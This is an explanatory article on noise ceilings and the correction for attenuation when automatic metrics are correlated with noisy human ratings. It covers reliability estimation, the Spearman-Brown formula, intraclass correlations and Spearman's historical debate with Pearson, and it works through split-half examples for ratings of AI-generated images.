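# Noise ceilings and correction for attenuation when metrics are correlated with human ratings

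## How unreliable ratings limit a correlation

An automatic metric is a computer program that scores something people would otherwise judge, such as the quality of a translation, an essay or a recorded voice. Researchers usually validate a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings of the same items. But the ratings are noisy. Two people often give the same essay different marks, and no metric can predict the part of a mark that depends on who gave it. Even a perfect metric will therefore correlate with the ratings at less than 1. The correlation that a perfect metric should reach is the noise ceiling, and the lowering of a correlation by noise is attenuation. The psychologist Charles Spearman described attenuation in 1904, along with a correction that is still used.

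To interpret a correlation of 0.40 between a metric and human ratings, we need to know how noisy the ratings are. A correlation of 0.40 means that the metric accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ratings. But if the ratings are mostly noise, that may be nearly all the variance a metric could account for.

### Correlation and true scores

Pearson's correlation coefficient, the usual choice for this comparison, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The calculation begins with the covariance. For each item one multiplies the metric's distance from its own average by the rating's distance from its average, and the covariance is the mean of these products over all items. It is large when the metric gives high scores to the items that people rate highly. Dividing it by the two standard deviations removes the units and leaves a number between −1 and 1:

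r(M, Y) = cov(M, Y) / [SD(M) × SD(Y)]

M stands for the metric's scores and Y for the ratings. Adding two points to every rating, or doubling every rating, doesn't change r, the correlation between M and Y.

Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of psychological measurement, treats a rating as the sum of two parts:

Y = T + e

T is the item's true score, the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of raters drawn from the same population. e is rater noise, the observed rating minus T. If an essay would average 6.2 over all qualified markers and one marker gives it a 7, T is 6.2 and e is 0.8.

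A "true score" can still be wrong, because it describes a population of raters, and a whole population can agree on something mistaken. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* gives the example of using a bathroom scale to measure height. Averaging many weighings makes the result very steady, but it still isn't a height. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look to people on foot, similarly warns that its noise ceiling bounds agreement only with the population its participants came from.

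Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, states the usual assumptions about the noise: it averages zero, it is uncorrelated with the true scores, and one rater's noise is uncorrelated with another's. If raters are assigned to items at random, the first two follow almost automatically, because T is by definition the average from which the ratings deviate. They hold even on a scale capped at 10, because the cap also keeps an excellent essay's population average below 10. The third assumption fails much more easily, because raters who trained together or discussed the items may err in the same direction on the same item.

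Since T and e are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. Reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores:

reliability of Y = var(T) / var(Y) = var(T) / [var(T) + var(e)]

If the true scores have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3, the ratings have a variance of 4 and a reliability of 0.25. At a reliability of 0.50, the noise has the same variance as the true scores. Reliability depends on the items as well as the raters, so a reliability figure applies only to one set of ratings of one kind of material.

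### Deriving the noise ceiling

Now put the two parts of the rating into the covariance. Covariances are additive, so

cov(M, Y) = cov(M, T) + cov(M, e)

This much is algebra and needs no assumption about the metric. The next step does: it sets cov(M, e) to zero. Because the noise is already uncorrelated with the true scores, this amounts to saying that the metric's errors are unrelated to the raters' noise. The metric then covaries with the ratings exactly as much as it covaries with the true scores, and noise has taken nothing away from the top of the fraction. Its effect is on the bottom, where it widens the spread of the ratings:

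r(M, Y) = cov(M, T) / [SD(M) × SD(Y)]

Multiplying and dividing by SD(T) splits this into two factors:

r(M, Y) = {cov(M, T) / [SD(M) × SD(T)]} × {SD(T) / SD(Y)}

The factor in the left-hand braces is the correlation of the metric with the true scores. The ratio of standard deviations beside it is the square root of var(T)/var(Y), which is the square root of the reliability. Hence

r(M, Y) = r(M, T) × √(reliability of Y)

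Because no correlation exceeds 1, a metric's correlation with Y can be at most √(reliability of Y), which is called the noise ceiling. A metric reaches it only if its scores correlate perfectly with the true scores. Uto derives the same result for an ideal essay scorer and checks it by simulation, using 1,000 essays, two noisy markers per essay and 100 repetitions. In the noisiest condition, the correlation between the true scores and the averaged marks was 0.802, compared with 0.806 from the formula.

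The metric may also be noisy, as when retraining a neural network gives somewhat different scores. This noise lowers r(M, T), so the equation already includes its effect. Some researchers prefer to correct for it too, using the reliabilities of both the metric and the ratings. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does this for networks that predict how authentic an image looks. It measures the model's reliability as the average correlation between the predictions of ten variants, and calculates a ceiling that accounts for noise in both the model and the ratings.

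### What a correlation of 0.40 is worth

The answer for the 0.40 metric follows by division.

| Reliability of the ratings | Noise ceiling | 0.40 as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 89% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 57% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 42% |

With ratings as unreliable as those in the top row, a better metric could correlate only slightly better with them. With a reliability of 0.90, a correlation of 0.40 means that the metric misses most of what the raters have in common. The right-hand column is also the corrected correlation, because 0.40 divided by the ceiling estimates r(M, T). Squaring it gives the share of true-score variance that the metric accounts for: 80%, 32% and 18%.

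In published studies, observed correlations fall both close to the ceiling and well below it. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of 0.70 between attractiveness ratings based on static and on dynamic material. Both sets of ratings come from humans, so noise enters twice and the limit is the reliability itself, not its square root. With a retest reliability of 0.73 taken from the literature, the observed 0.70 is about 96% of the possible maximum. With a reliability of 0.84 from another study, it is only 83%. The paper warns against treating either figure as a close estimate, which seems right given how much the result depends on the choice of reliability. In the street-safety study, by contrast, the model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262, little more than a third of the study's estimated ceiling of 0.737. Rater noise does limit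 that result, but the model could still improve substantially.

### How a metric can pass the ceiling

Sometimes a metric scores above the ceiling. One explanation is that cov(M, e) is not zero. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* treats the general case, in which two measured variables share a source of error and the variance of the shared part is added to or subtracted from their covariance. When it is added, the correlation rises and the ceiling formula no longer applies.

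A metric that shares even a small part of the raters' noise can exceed the ceiling. Suppose again that the true scores have variance 1 and the noise has variance 3, so the reliability is 0.25 and the ceiling is 0.50. A metric that reproduced the true scores exactly would correlate with the ratings at 0.50. A metric equal to the true score plus one fifth of the raters' noise measures the true scores less well, correlating with them at 0.94, but it correlates with the ratings at 0.76.

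*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) states the bound for an ideal model whose predictions contain no rater noise, and the bound depends on that condition. The condition fails if a metric is fitted to the same ratings that later serve as the test. Less obviously, it can also fail if the same people rate both the training items and the test items. With a panel of four, for example, a metric can learn that these four dislike long sentences more than most readers do, which improves its test result but doesn't help it predict the ratings of the wider population. The metric and the ratings also share noise when raters see the metric's score before they give their own.

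Uto points out that averaging does not remove biases that raters share in the same direction, so the real ceiling may lie below the calculated one. The calculated ceiling can be too high because every practical estimate of reliability starts from agreement between ratings, and a bias common to a particular panel looks like agreement about the items.

### More raters per item

We can't observe var(T) directly, but we can estimate it from two raters who judge the same items. If their ratings are T + e₁ and T + e₂, and the noise terms are unrelated to each other and to T, the ratings share only T, so their covariance is var(T). Dividing this covariance by the variance of a rating, assumed to be the same for both raters, gives their expected correlation, var(T)/var(Y), which is the reliability of one rating. *Classical Measurement Errors* likewise states that the correlation between any two equivalent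 measurements equals the squared correlation of either one with the true scores.

Reliability is easily confused with the correlation between one rating and the true score, which is its square root. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog correctly describes its reliability coefficient as the squared correlation between one person's label and the true label, but a few lines later incorrectly describes it as the unsquared correlation between one person's score and the average of infinitely many others. With a reliability of 0.25, one rating correlates at 0.25 with another rating and at 0.50 with the true score, because the other rating also contains noise and the true score does not.

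Most studies average several ratings per item, and averaging shrinks the noise. If k raters have independent noise of equal variance, the noise in their mean has variance var(e)/k, while the true scores stay as they were. Putting that into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

reliability of a mean of k ratings = k × ρ / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

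Here ρ is the single-rater reliability. The table below gives the results for ρ = 0.25, and its last column is for a metric that correlates at 0.80 with the true scores.

| Raters per item | Reliability of the mean | Noise ceiling | Expected raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

So one paper could report a correlation of 0.40 and another 0.70 for the same metric on the same items, and the difference might be due entirely to how many raters each team used. Each added rater also helps less than the one before. By the formula, a reliability of 0.90 would take 27 raters per item, and going from 10 raters to 27 raises the ceiling only from 0.88 to 0.95.

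Single-rater values this low are common for subjective judgements. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how well models capture the meaning of words in context, reports single-rater reliabilities of 0.400, 0.271 and 0.245 in its three rating conditions. Its items had between 8 and 20 ratings each, so it repeatedly drew eight per item to make them comparable, and the means of eight had reliabilities between 0.72 and 0.84. As a check, it shuffled ratings across items 1,000 times, and the reliability of the resulting means stayed below 0.13 in 95% of the shuffles. The street-safety ratings were even less reliable, at 0.138 for a single rating. Their ceiling rises from 0.366 for one rating per image to 0.780 for ten and 0.870 for twenty (calculating from the printed reliability gives values a few thousandths higher).

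A reliability figure therefore means little until one knows which score it describes. In *Intraclass Correlations*, Shrout and Fleiss (1979) discuss a study of interpersonal warmth in which 30 observers rated 15 targets. The mean of the 30 ratings had a reliability of 0.90, but a single observer's rating had a reliability under 0.30. The investigator had not reported the lower figure, although her conclusions were about single observers.

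### Kinds of reliability

The correlation between different people's ratings of the same items estimates inter-rater reliability, which counts anything specific to one rater as noise. This measure is the natural choice when the true score is an average over people.

Test-retest reliability comes from having the items rated again later. If the same raters return, it measures how closely their new ratings match their earlier ones. A rater who dislikes long sentences will probably still dislike them next month, so that preference counts as reliable in a retest but as noise in an inter-rater estimate. Retest values from the same raters therefore tend to be higher, and researchers in some fields have long disputed which of the two estimates to use in the correction. If new raters from the same population do the second round, individual preferences no longer carry over, and the correlation between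 the two rounds of averages estimates the inter-rater reliability of an average. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) uses a retest to check a proposed ceiling, whose square should match the test-retest correlation.

Split-half reliability can be estimated from a single round of ratings. The researcher divides the raters into two groups, averages each group's ratings for every item, and correlates the two lists of averages. Because each average uses only half the raters, this correlation underestimates the reliability of the full panel's averages. The Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 corrects for this. In the street-safety study, the half-panels correlated at 0.356 on average, which the formula raises to 0.525.

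Papers most often report an intraclass correlation (ICC), one of a family of estimates that compare the variance between items with the variance within them. Shrout and Fleiss give six forms, one for each combination of three study designs and two kinds of score, a single rating or a mean. In the notation ICC(1,4), the 1 stands for the design and the 4 means the score is a mean of four ratings. They applied all six forms to a dataset in which four judges rated six targets. The ceilings in the last column are the square roots of the ICCs for mean ratings.

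| Design | One rating | Mean of four | Ceiling for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different randomly chosen raters for each item: ICC(1) | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| The same raters for all items, a random sample of possible raters: ICC(2) | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| The same raters for all items, and only they matter: ICC(3) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Every row uses the same 24 ratings. The values differ because the judges differed greatly in harshness, and the forms of ICC treat harshness differently. ICC(2) measures agreement, so if one judge scores every target two points lower than the others do, that difference counts as error. ICC(3) measures only consistency, which means how closely the judges put the targets in the same order with the same spacing. Under ICC(1), each target has its own raters, so harshness can't be separated from other noise and is counted as error.

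The choice of ICC for a noise ceiling depends on how raters were assigned to items. When one panel rates every item, a harsh judge lowers all the averages by the same amount, which doesn't change a correlation. Shrout and Fleiss therefore recommend ICC(3) for judging how far unreliable ratings have attenuated a correlation in that design. Many papers report it as Cronbach's alpha. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that alpha is the consistency ICC for a mean. When each item has a different set of raters, one essay may get two harsh markers and another two lenient ones. Harshness then affects the comparison between items, so ICC(1) is the form to use. Picking the wrong row in the example would misplace the ceiling by as much as 0.29.

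Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, object to choosing a statistical model in advance. They recommend computing all three single-rating forms of the ICC where the same raters or measurements cover every item. Near-equal values mean that the raters do not differ systematically, but if the consistency value is clearly above the agreement value, they do, and the one-way ICC(1) is misleading. This comparison needs no extra ratings and would immediately show the problem in the four judges' data.

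### More raters or more items

Rater noise is easy to confuse with sampling error, which comes from testing a metric on a limited number of items; another hundred essays would have given a slightly different r. Schmidt and Hunter (1999) note that the attenuation formula is exact for a whole population, but that in an ordinary sample the correlation and the reliabilities all have sampling error.

Adding items reduces that uncertainty but not the attenuation. With 100 items, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.55. With 1,000 items, the interval is about 0.35 to 0.45. It narrows around 0.40 even if the metric's correlation with the true scores is 0.80. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows attenuation in real data from psychological tests. It cut the measures down to lower levels of reliability 1,000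 times, and the average observed correlation fell below the underlying one. *A standard for test reliability in group research* points out that extra cases can make up for attenuation in a significance test, where the aim is to show that a correlation differs from zero, but not when the aim is to estimate its size.

Sampling error alone can also put a metric above its ceiling. The ceiling is an expected value, so with only a few dozen items, a very good metric's correlation can exceed it by chance. The estimated ceiling may also be too low, because it comes from the same small set of items.

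A team that can afford a fixed number of ratings must choose between rating more items, which reduces sampling error, and collecting more ratings per item, which reduces attenuation. Suppose it can afford 1,000 ratings, the single-rater reliability is 0.25, and the metric's correlation with the true scores is 0.80. One rating for each of 1,000 items would give a raw correlation of about 0.40 with a standard error near 0.027. Ten ratings for each of 100 items would give about 0.70 with a standard error near 0.051. After division by the ceiling, both designs estimate the true correlation with a standard error of 0.05 to 0.06 if the reliability is known. With only one rating per item, however, the team can't estimate the reliability from its own data. It would have to use an estimate from another study and assume that the raters and items there were similar to its own.

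## Spearman's 1904 example: a correlation of 0.38 corrected to 1

When Charles Spearman published the correction for attenuation, earlier studies had found almost no correlation between simple mental tests and ratings of intelligence. He suspected that poor measurement was hiding a real relationship (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*). Measurements of the same person varied randomly from one trial to the next, and he saw that this variation must pull a correlation towards zero.

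Testing more people reduces sampling error but doesn't remove this effect. George Udny Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, derives the effect in a few lines and remarks that "no mere increase in the number of observations" can lessen it. Spearman (1910), in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, points out that people who judge a relationship by general impression rather than statistics are misled in the same way, and are worse off because they have no coefficient to correct.

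### Three observations of P and three of Q

Spearman's formula extends the reasoning behind the noise ceiling to two noisy measurements. If X and Y both contain independent noise, their covariance is still the covariance of their true scores, but noise now widens both standard deviations. Solving for the correlation between the true scores gives

r(true X, true Y) = r(X, Y) / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

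To estimate the reliabilities, Spearman repeated the measurements. In his 1904 example he had three observations each of two characteristics, P and Q. That makes nine possible correlations between an observation of P and an observation of Q, and their mean was 0.38. The observations of P correlated with one another at 0.58 on average, and the observations of Q at only 0.22. Hence

0.38 / √(0.58 × 0.22) = 0.38 / 0.357 = 1.06

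Spearman reported the corrected correlation as approximately 1. The raw correlation implies that P and Q share 14% of their variance, and the corrected one implies that they share all of it. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* quotes the statistician Karl Jöreskog as saying that when the corrected coefficient is near 1, researchers conclude that the two tests measure the same trait.

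As a second check, Spearman merged the three observations of each characteristic and correlated the merged values. Merging averages out some of the noise, so the correlation should rise, and it rose to 0.66. The Spearman-Brown formula, published six years later, gives the merged observations a reliability of 0.81 for P and 0.46 for Q, which predicts a correlation of 1.06 × √(0.81 × 0.46), or about 0.65.

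This agreement confirmed the arithmetic, but it could not have exposed a failure of the formula's assumptions. The correlation between two sums depends only on the variances and correlations of their parts, a result that Spearman used in his own 1910 proof, as Traub notes in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*. If all the observations have the same variance, the averages of 0.38, 0.58 and 0.22 fix the merged correlation at 0.65, whether or not the errors are random.

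### When the errors are not independent

Spearman named two such failures. Errors shared by the measurements of P and Q make the corrected value too large, because they raise the 0.38 without reflecting any relation between the true scores. The corrected value is too small when repeated observations of the same characteristic share errors, because these raise the 0.58 or the 0.22 and so overstate the reliability of the observations.

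Linked errors arise easily when both measurements come from the same occasion. Curley and Wetcher-Hendricks (2022), in *Correction for Attenuation of the Multiple Correlation Coefficient Given Non-Independent Error Scores*, give the example of a student who is ill on the day of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and does worse than usual in both the verbal and the mathematics part. They use a formula that Zimmerman and Williams published in 1977, which subtracts the part of the raw correlation that comes from the linked errors:

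r(true X, true Y) = [r(X, Y) − r(errors) × √(1 − reliability of X) × √(1 − reliability of Y)] / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

With r(errors) at zero, this is Spearman's formula. Putting other values into it shows how much his example depends on the assumption.

| Correlation between the errors in P and Q | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 |
| 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.74 |

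A correlation of 0.20 between the errors would be hard to notice, but it would change the conclusion from P and Q being the same thing to P and Q sharing about half their variance. The 1977 formula rarely solves the problem in practice, because researchers seldom know how strongly the errors correlate. Curley and Wetcher-Hendricks quote an earlier assessment that the formula's importance is theoretical.

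Psychologists who worked on reliability after Spearman worried about the opposite error, estimating reliability too high. Traub cites Truman Kelley, who in 1923 objected to estimating reliability by giving the same test twice, because people remember their earlier answers and repeat their earlier mistakes. A rater who remembers the mark she gave last time has the same effect. If memory had raised the average correlation among the observations of Q from 0.22 to 0.40, Spearman's corrected value would have been 0.79. Both errors can occur in one dataset, so we can't assume that a corrected correlation is wrong in a particular direction.

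### Pearson's attack and the papers of 1910

Karl Pearson, the statistician who had worked out the mathematics of the correlation coefficient, criticized the formula in the year it appeared. According to Traub, Pearson had found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers for every characteristic he studied, physical or mental. Spearman argued that measurement error had lowered the mental correlations. Using reliability estimates from his own work, he corrected 0.5 to 0.8, which implies a reliability of about 0.63. The result depended on this reliability, which came from a different set of observers than Pearson's. If the true reliability of Pearson's data had been 0.80, the corrected correlation would have been only 0.63.

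Pearson objected that Spearman had given no proof of the formula, and called it "clearly wrong" because it could produce correlations greater than 1. He also mocked the figure of 0.22, writing that if two observers of the same thing agreed so poorly, Spearman must have hired "the most incompetent observers", instructed them badly, or chosen a characteristic better suited to guessing.

He was right that the proof was missing, and Spearman published one in 1907. The complaint about the observers looks weaker now, because a single-rater reliability of 0.22 is ordinary for subjective judgements, and the street-safety ratings had a lower one. Careful instructions might raise reliability, but people still disagree about these things after receiving them.

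Yule then found a clearer proof, which Spearman and William Brown both published in 1910, crediting him. It made plain that the errors in all the measurements must be independent of one another. Spearman had warned of linked errors in 1904, but his first proof did not emphasise this condition, according to Traub.

Spearman reports that by 1910 his critics no longer called the formula mathematically incorrect. They accepted it for truly accidental errors but doubted that errors in psychology were of that kind.

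Brown (1910) pressed this objection in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities* and proposed a way to test it. Suppose we measure X and Y twice, getting x₁ and y₁ the first time and x₂ and y₂ the second. If the errors are independent, the covariance of x₁ with y₁ and the covariance of x₂ with y₂ should both equal the covariance of the true scores, so they should differ only by sampling error. In 1913 Brown reported results that he claimed showed the errors were not accidental.

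A difference between the two covariances is a warning, but its absence proves little. If a student's mood affects both tests to the same degree on each day, it will inflate x₁y₁ and x₂y₂ equally. Comparing x₁y₁ with x₁y₂ is more informative, because x₁ and y₂ come from different days and so have no shared mood.

Brown preferred to remove unwanted influences before measuring instead of correcting for them afterwards. He tested three groups of London schoolchildren between 11 and 12 years old (66 boys, 39 girls, and 40 boys from a different type of school). The narrow age range kept age differences from creating a correlation between two abilities that both improve as children grow up. But it didn't reduce random error, and a narrow group makes attenuation worse because the true scores vary less while the noise stays the same.

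According to Traub, Spearman replied that the correction applies only to accidental errors, and that a researcher who finds that errors are linked should design a better experiment. He answered the suggestion that psychologists should measure so well that they need no correction by asking how they would know they had succeeded without using the formula. This is a good answer, although strictly they need only the reliabilities. He attributed corrected values above 1 to sampling error and recommended setting them to 1.

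### Why a corrected value can exceed 1

A corrected correlation is a ratio of estimates, so sampling error in the numerator or denominator can push it above 1.

If we know the reliability of the ratings exactly, the corrected correlation exceeds 1 whenever the raw correlation happens to be above the noise ceiling. For a metric that correlates at 0.90 with the true scores, the approximate chances of this are as follows, assuming normally distributed scores.

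| Items | Ratings with reliability 0.25 | Ratings with reliability 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 1% |
| 200 | 18% | below 0.1% |
| 500 | 7% | below 0.1% |

Low reliability makes a corrected correlation above 1 more likely. The expected raw correlation of 0.45 is only 0.05 below the ceiling of 0.50, so a small fluctuation can push it above the ceiling. Weak correlations also fluctuate more than strong ones in samples of the same size. If a metric tracked the true scores perfectly, its corrected correlation would exceed 1 in about half of all samples at any reliability below 1. Pearson was therefore wrong to treat such values as proof that the formula is false.

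We usually have to estimate the reliability too, which adds another source of error. In Spearman's example, an average correlation of 0.30 among the observations of Q would have given a corrected value of 0.91, and an average of 0.14 would have given 1.33. Lowering the actual average of 0.22 by 0.08 changes the corrected value much more than raising it by the same amount, because the corrected value grows without limit as the reliability approaches zero. If the estimated reliability is negative, as can happen in a small sample, the formula has no answer.

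Published estimates of reliability can differ widely even for one kind of judgement. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied which concepts one language model can convey to another in words. For 37 of the concepts that the models did not fully convey, the researchers found earlier studies of human agreement, and in nine cases the coefficient for a single rater was below 0.40. For the quality of exercises in educational materials, the single-rater figures ranged from 0.13 to 0.55. If a metric correlated at 0.45 with one rater's scores, the corrected correlation would be 1.25 using the lowest figure and 0.61 using the highest.

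A confidence interval shows this uncertainty better than a single number. A common method is to resample the items with replacement and recalculate both the raw correlation and the reliability each time. If the interval for a corrected correlation runs from 0.70 to 1.30, the data are consistent with a perfect metric and also with one that fails to explain about half of the true-score variance. Spangher and colleagues are similarly careful when they estimate how well a concept can be conveyed, and call a concept limited only if the upper end of the 95% interval for its limit is below their threshold.

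Spearman's rule of setting corrected values above 1 to 1 is harmless when reporting a single result, provided the reader also sees the original figure. But it biases the average of many results downward, because it leaves low values unchanged. For example, with a perfect metric, 50 items and a known reliability of 0.25, the rule would lower the average to about 0.91.

Schumacker also recommends reporting 1, but explains a value above 1 differently, as a sign that the measurement error is not random. Simulations by Curley and Wetcher-Hendricks show that this can happen. They gave three variables a reliability of 0.50 each and studied the multiple correlation, which is the correlation between one variable and the best weighted combination of the other two. When the true scores correlated at 0.50 with one another, the true multiple correlation was 0.60.

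When the errors correlated at 0.20, the raw multiple correlation averaged 0.44 and the value after Spearman's correction averaged 0.78. The corrected value was slightly further above the true value than the raw value was below it. When the errors correlated at 0.60, the corrected value averaged 1.07. Sampling error doesn't explain these results, because each average comes from 500 simulated samples of 1,000 cases. With independent errors and a true value of 0.77, the correction was almost perfectly accurate.

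Resampling doesn't protect against linked errors, because it measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, and linked errors shift the estimate in every sample. Curley and Wetcher-Hendricks also analysed how strongly life expectancy in 187 countries relates to carbon dioxide emissions and urban population, treating long-run averages as the true scores and a single year as the noisy observation. When they resampled the countries 1,000 times, the 95% interval for the Spearman-corrected value did not contain the true multiple correlation of 0.83.

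A corrected correlation can also exceed 1 if the correction uses the wrong reliability. Suppose a metric correlates at 0.70 with the mean of ten ratings, and a single rating has a reliability of 0.25. Dividing 0.70 by √0.25 gives 1.40. The correct reliability is that of the ten-rating mean, 0.77, and dividing by √0.77 gives 0.80.

A corrected correlation can also be too high because some reliability coefficients are only lower bounds, and correcting with a reliability that is too low raises the result too much. According to Traub, Louis Guttman showed in 1945 that a single administration of a test gives at best a lower bound on its reliability, and Cronbach's alpha is one of the bounds he derived. When a corrected correlation exceeds 1, it makes sense to check first that the reliability belongs to the scores being correlated, and then to look at the interval. An interval wholly above 1 is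 a reason to suspect linked errors.

### Correcting for the ratings only, or for both sides

Even a sound correction has limits, which Schumacker summarises from a 1996 review by Muchinsky. It doesn't improve the measures or their power to predict anything, and it is no substitute for precise measurement. Corrected and uncorrected correlations are also not directly comparable, so a table that ranks one metric by its raw correlation and another by its corrected correlation is meaningless.

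Muchinsky also warned against using corrected correlations in significance tests. With 60 items, a raw correlation of 0.20 does not differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Dividing it by a ceiling of 0.50 gives 0.40, which would be highly significant under the ordinary test for 60 items. But the division adds no evidence, because it doubles the standard error along with the correlation, and the ordinary test does not account for this.

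The correction is still useful for telling whether two sets of measures correlate weakly because of noise or because they really have little in common, but only when the estimates are precise enough. A corrected value of 0.50 is precise enough if its interval runs from 0.40 to 0.60, but not if it runs from 0.10 to 1.10.

The right formula also depends on what we want to know. Spearman asked about the relationship between two underlying characteristics, so he corrected for noise in the observations of both P and Q. Someone who validates an automatic metric usually wants to know how well its actual scores track the raters' shared judgement. The metric's users will get those scores, noise included, so the correction should remove only the effect of noise in the ratings, which is done by dividing the raw correlation by the noise ceiling.

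For the metric that correlates at 0.40 with ratings whose reliability is 0.50, that division gave 0.57. Suppose the metric's own scores also vary between runs, with a reliability of 0.80. Correcting for noise in both the ratings and the metric gives 0.63, the correlation we would expect if the user could average the metric over unlimited runs. If the user will run it once, 0.57 is the relevant figure. Personnel psychologists similarly correct for noise in job performance ratings but not in the hiring test, because employers have to make decisions with the test as it is.

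If P in Spearman's example is a metric and Q is the ratings, correcting only for Q gives 0.38 / √0.22 = 0.81, while correcting for both P and Q gives 1.06. The 0.81 is still slightly too high. P has a reliability of 0.58, so a single observation of it can correlate with Q's true scores at no more than √0.58, or 0.76, if the errors in P are independent of those scores. Even if P and Q were the same characteristic, as Spearman concluded, one observation of P would therefore leave at least 42% of the variance in Q's true scores unexplained.

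## Image ratings: estimating the ceiling by splitting the raters

Spearman could estimate reliability because he had measured everything three times. Most rating studies have only one round of ratings, but usually several people rate each item, so reliability can be estimated by comparing the raters with one another. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* illustrates this with an existing dataset in which 25 people rated, from 1 to 5, how real AI-generated pictures looked. The study excluded pictures that were never meant to look real, such as illustrations, and tested how well neural networks could predict the average ratings of the other 1,367.

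### The split-half procedure

The researchers estimated the noise ceiling in seven steps.

1. Divide the raters at random into two groups, here of 12 and 13 people.
2. Average each group's ratings for every picture, which gives two lists of averages.
3. Correlate the two lists.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with new random divisions, here 20 times in all.
5. Convert each correlation r to Fisher's z, which is ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], average the z values, and convert that average back to a correlation.
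6. Apply the Spearman-Brown formula for a doubled panel, 2r/(1 + r).
7. Take the square root.

A small invented example with four raters and five pictures can be worked by hand.

| Picture | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Putting raters 1 and 2 in one group gives averages of 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2. The other group's averages are 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2, and the two lists correlate at 0.71. Pairing rater 1 with rater 3 instead gives 0.11, and pairing rater 1 with rater 4 gives 0.61. These are the only three ways to split four raters into pairs. The corresponding z values are 0.88, 0.11 and 0.71, and their average, 0.57, converts back to a correlation of 0.51. The Spearman-Brown formula raises this to 0.68, and the square root is 0.82.

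The correlations range from 0.11 to 0.71, so one division is not enough. Fisher's z, which corrects for the skew in how correlations vary from sample to sample, matters much less, since averaging the three correlations directly would have given a ceiling of 0.80. With a large panel, the divisions give similar correlations, so step 5 changes almost nothing.

When every rater rates every picture, Cronbach's alpha estimates the same reliability without any random divisions. For the invented data, alpha is 0.53, compared with 0.68 from the split halves. They differ partly because the Spearman-Brown formula assumes that both groups' averages have the same variance, while in the last division one group's averages have six times the variance of the other's. With 25 raters and more than a thousand pictures, the two methods should nearly agree.

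For the real authenticity ratings, the half-panels correlated at 0.50. The formula raises this to 0.67, which gives a ceiling of 0.82. The same people also rated the pictures' quality and how well each picture matched its text prompt, and those ratings had ceilings of 0.87 and 0.83, respectively.

Raters often disagree about what looks real, even though the ceiling is 0.82. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards from 25 ratings to one gives a single-rater reliability of about 0.07. The ceiling is high because the average of 25 very noisy ratings is fairly steady.

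### When the model also varies

The researchers took six networks already trained on other image tasks and left them unchanged. To each they added a small component that learned to turn the network's output into a predicted rating. They trained ten versions for each network, starting from different random values. The average correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.50 for the weakest network to 0.63 for the strongest.

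The predictions of different versions of one network correlated at between 0.81 and 0.91, which serves as the model's reliability. For the strongest network it was 0.90, so the ceiling for a single version is

√(0.67 × 0.90) = 0.78

Across the six networks, these adjusted ceilings ranged from 0.74 to 0.78. The formula takes the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Using the ceiling of 0.82 instead of the reliability of 0.67 would give 0.86, which is higher than the 0.82 limit for a model with no noise.

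The authenticity study reports that its best models reached about 80% of the noise ceiling. That fits the adjusted ceiling, since 0.63 is 81% of the adjusted value (0.78) and 77% of the unadjusted one (0.82). As with the choice between correcting one side or both, the relevant figure depends on the use. The 77% applies to someone who will use a single trained network, while the 81% estimates how well the average of unlimited retrainings would track the true scores.

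Averaging all 60 versions of the six networks raised the correlation to 0.73, or 89% of the ceiling of 0.82. Reduced training noise explains only part of the gain, because averaging unlimited versions of the best network should raise its correlation only from 0.63 to about 0.66. Most of the improvement must come from combining networks whose errors differ. The researchers conclude that better prediction will require raters who agree more or models that vary less between training runs. But the best network's correlation of 0.63 was well below the adjusted ceiling of 0.78, so a better model could have improved on it without either change.

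The 0.82 ceiling may also not be a firm limit here, because the same 25 people rated the training and test pictures. The networks could therefore learn this panel's own tastes and exceed the ceiling.

The dataset contains evidence that the raters' noise is not purely random. The average authenticity and quality ratings correlated at 0.84, which is already above the authenticity ceiling. Correcting for noise in both gives

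0.84 / √(0.67 × 0.76) = 1.18

With 1,367 pictures, the sampling error of the 0.84 is about 0.01. Linked errors are a more likely explanation, because someone who dislikes a picture for personal reasons may mark it down on both scales. A program that reproduced this panel's quality ratings would therefore score above the authenticity ceiling without measuring authenticity.

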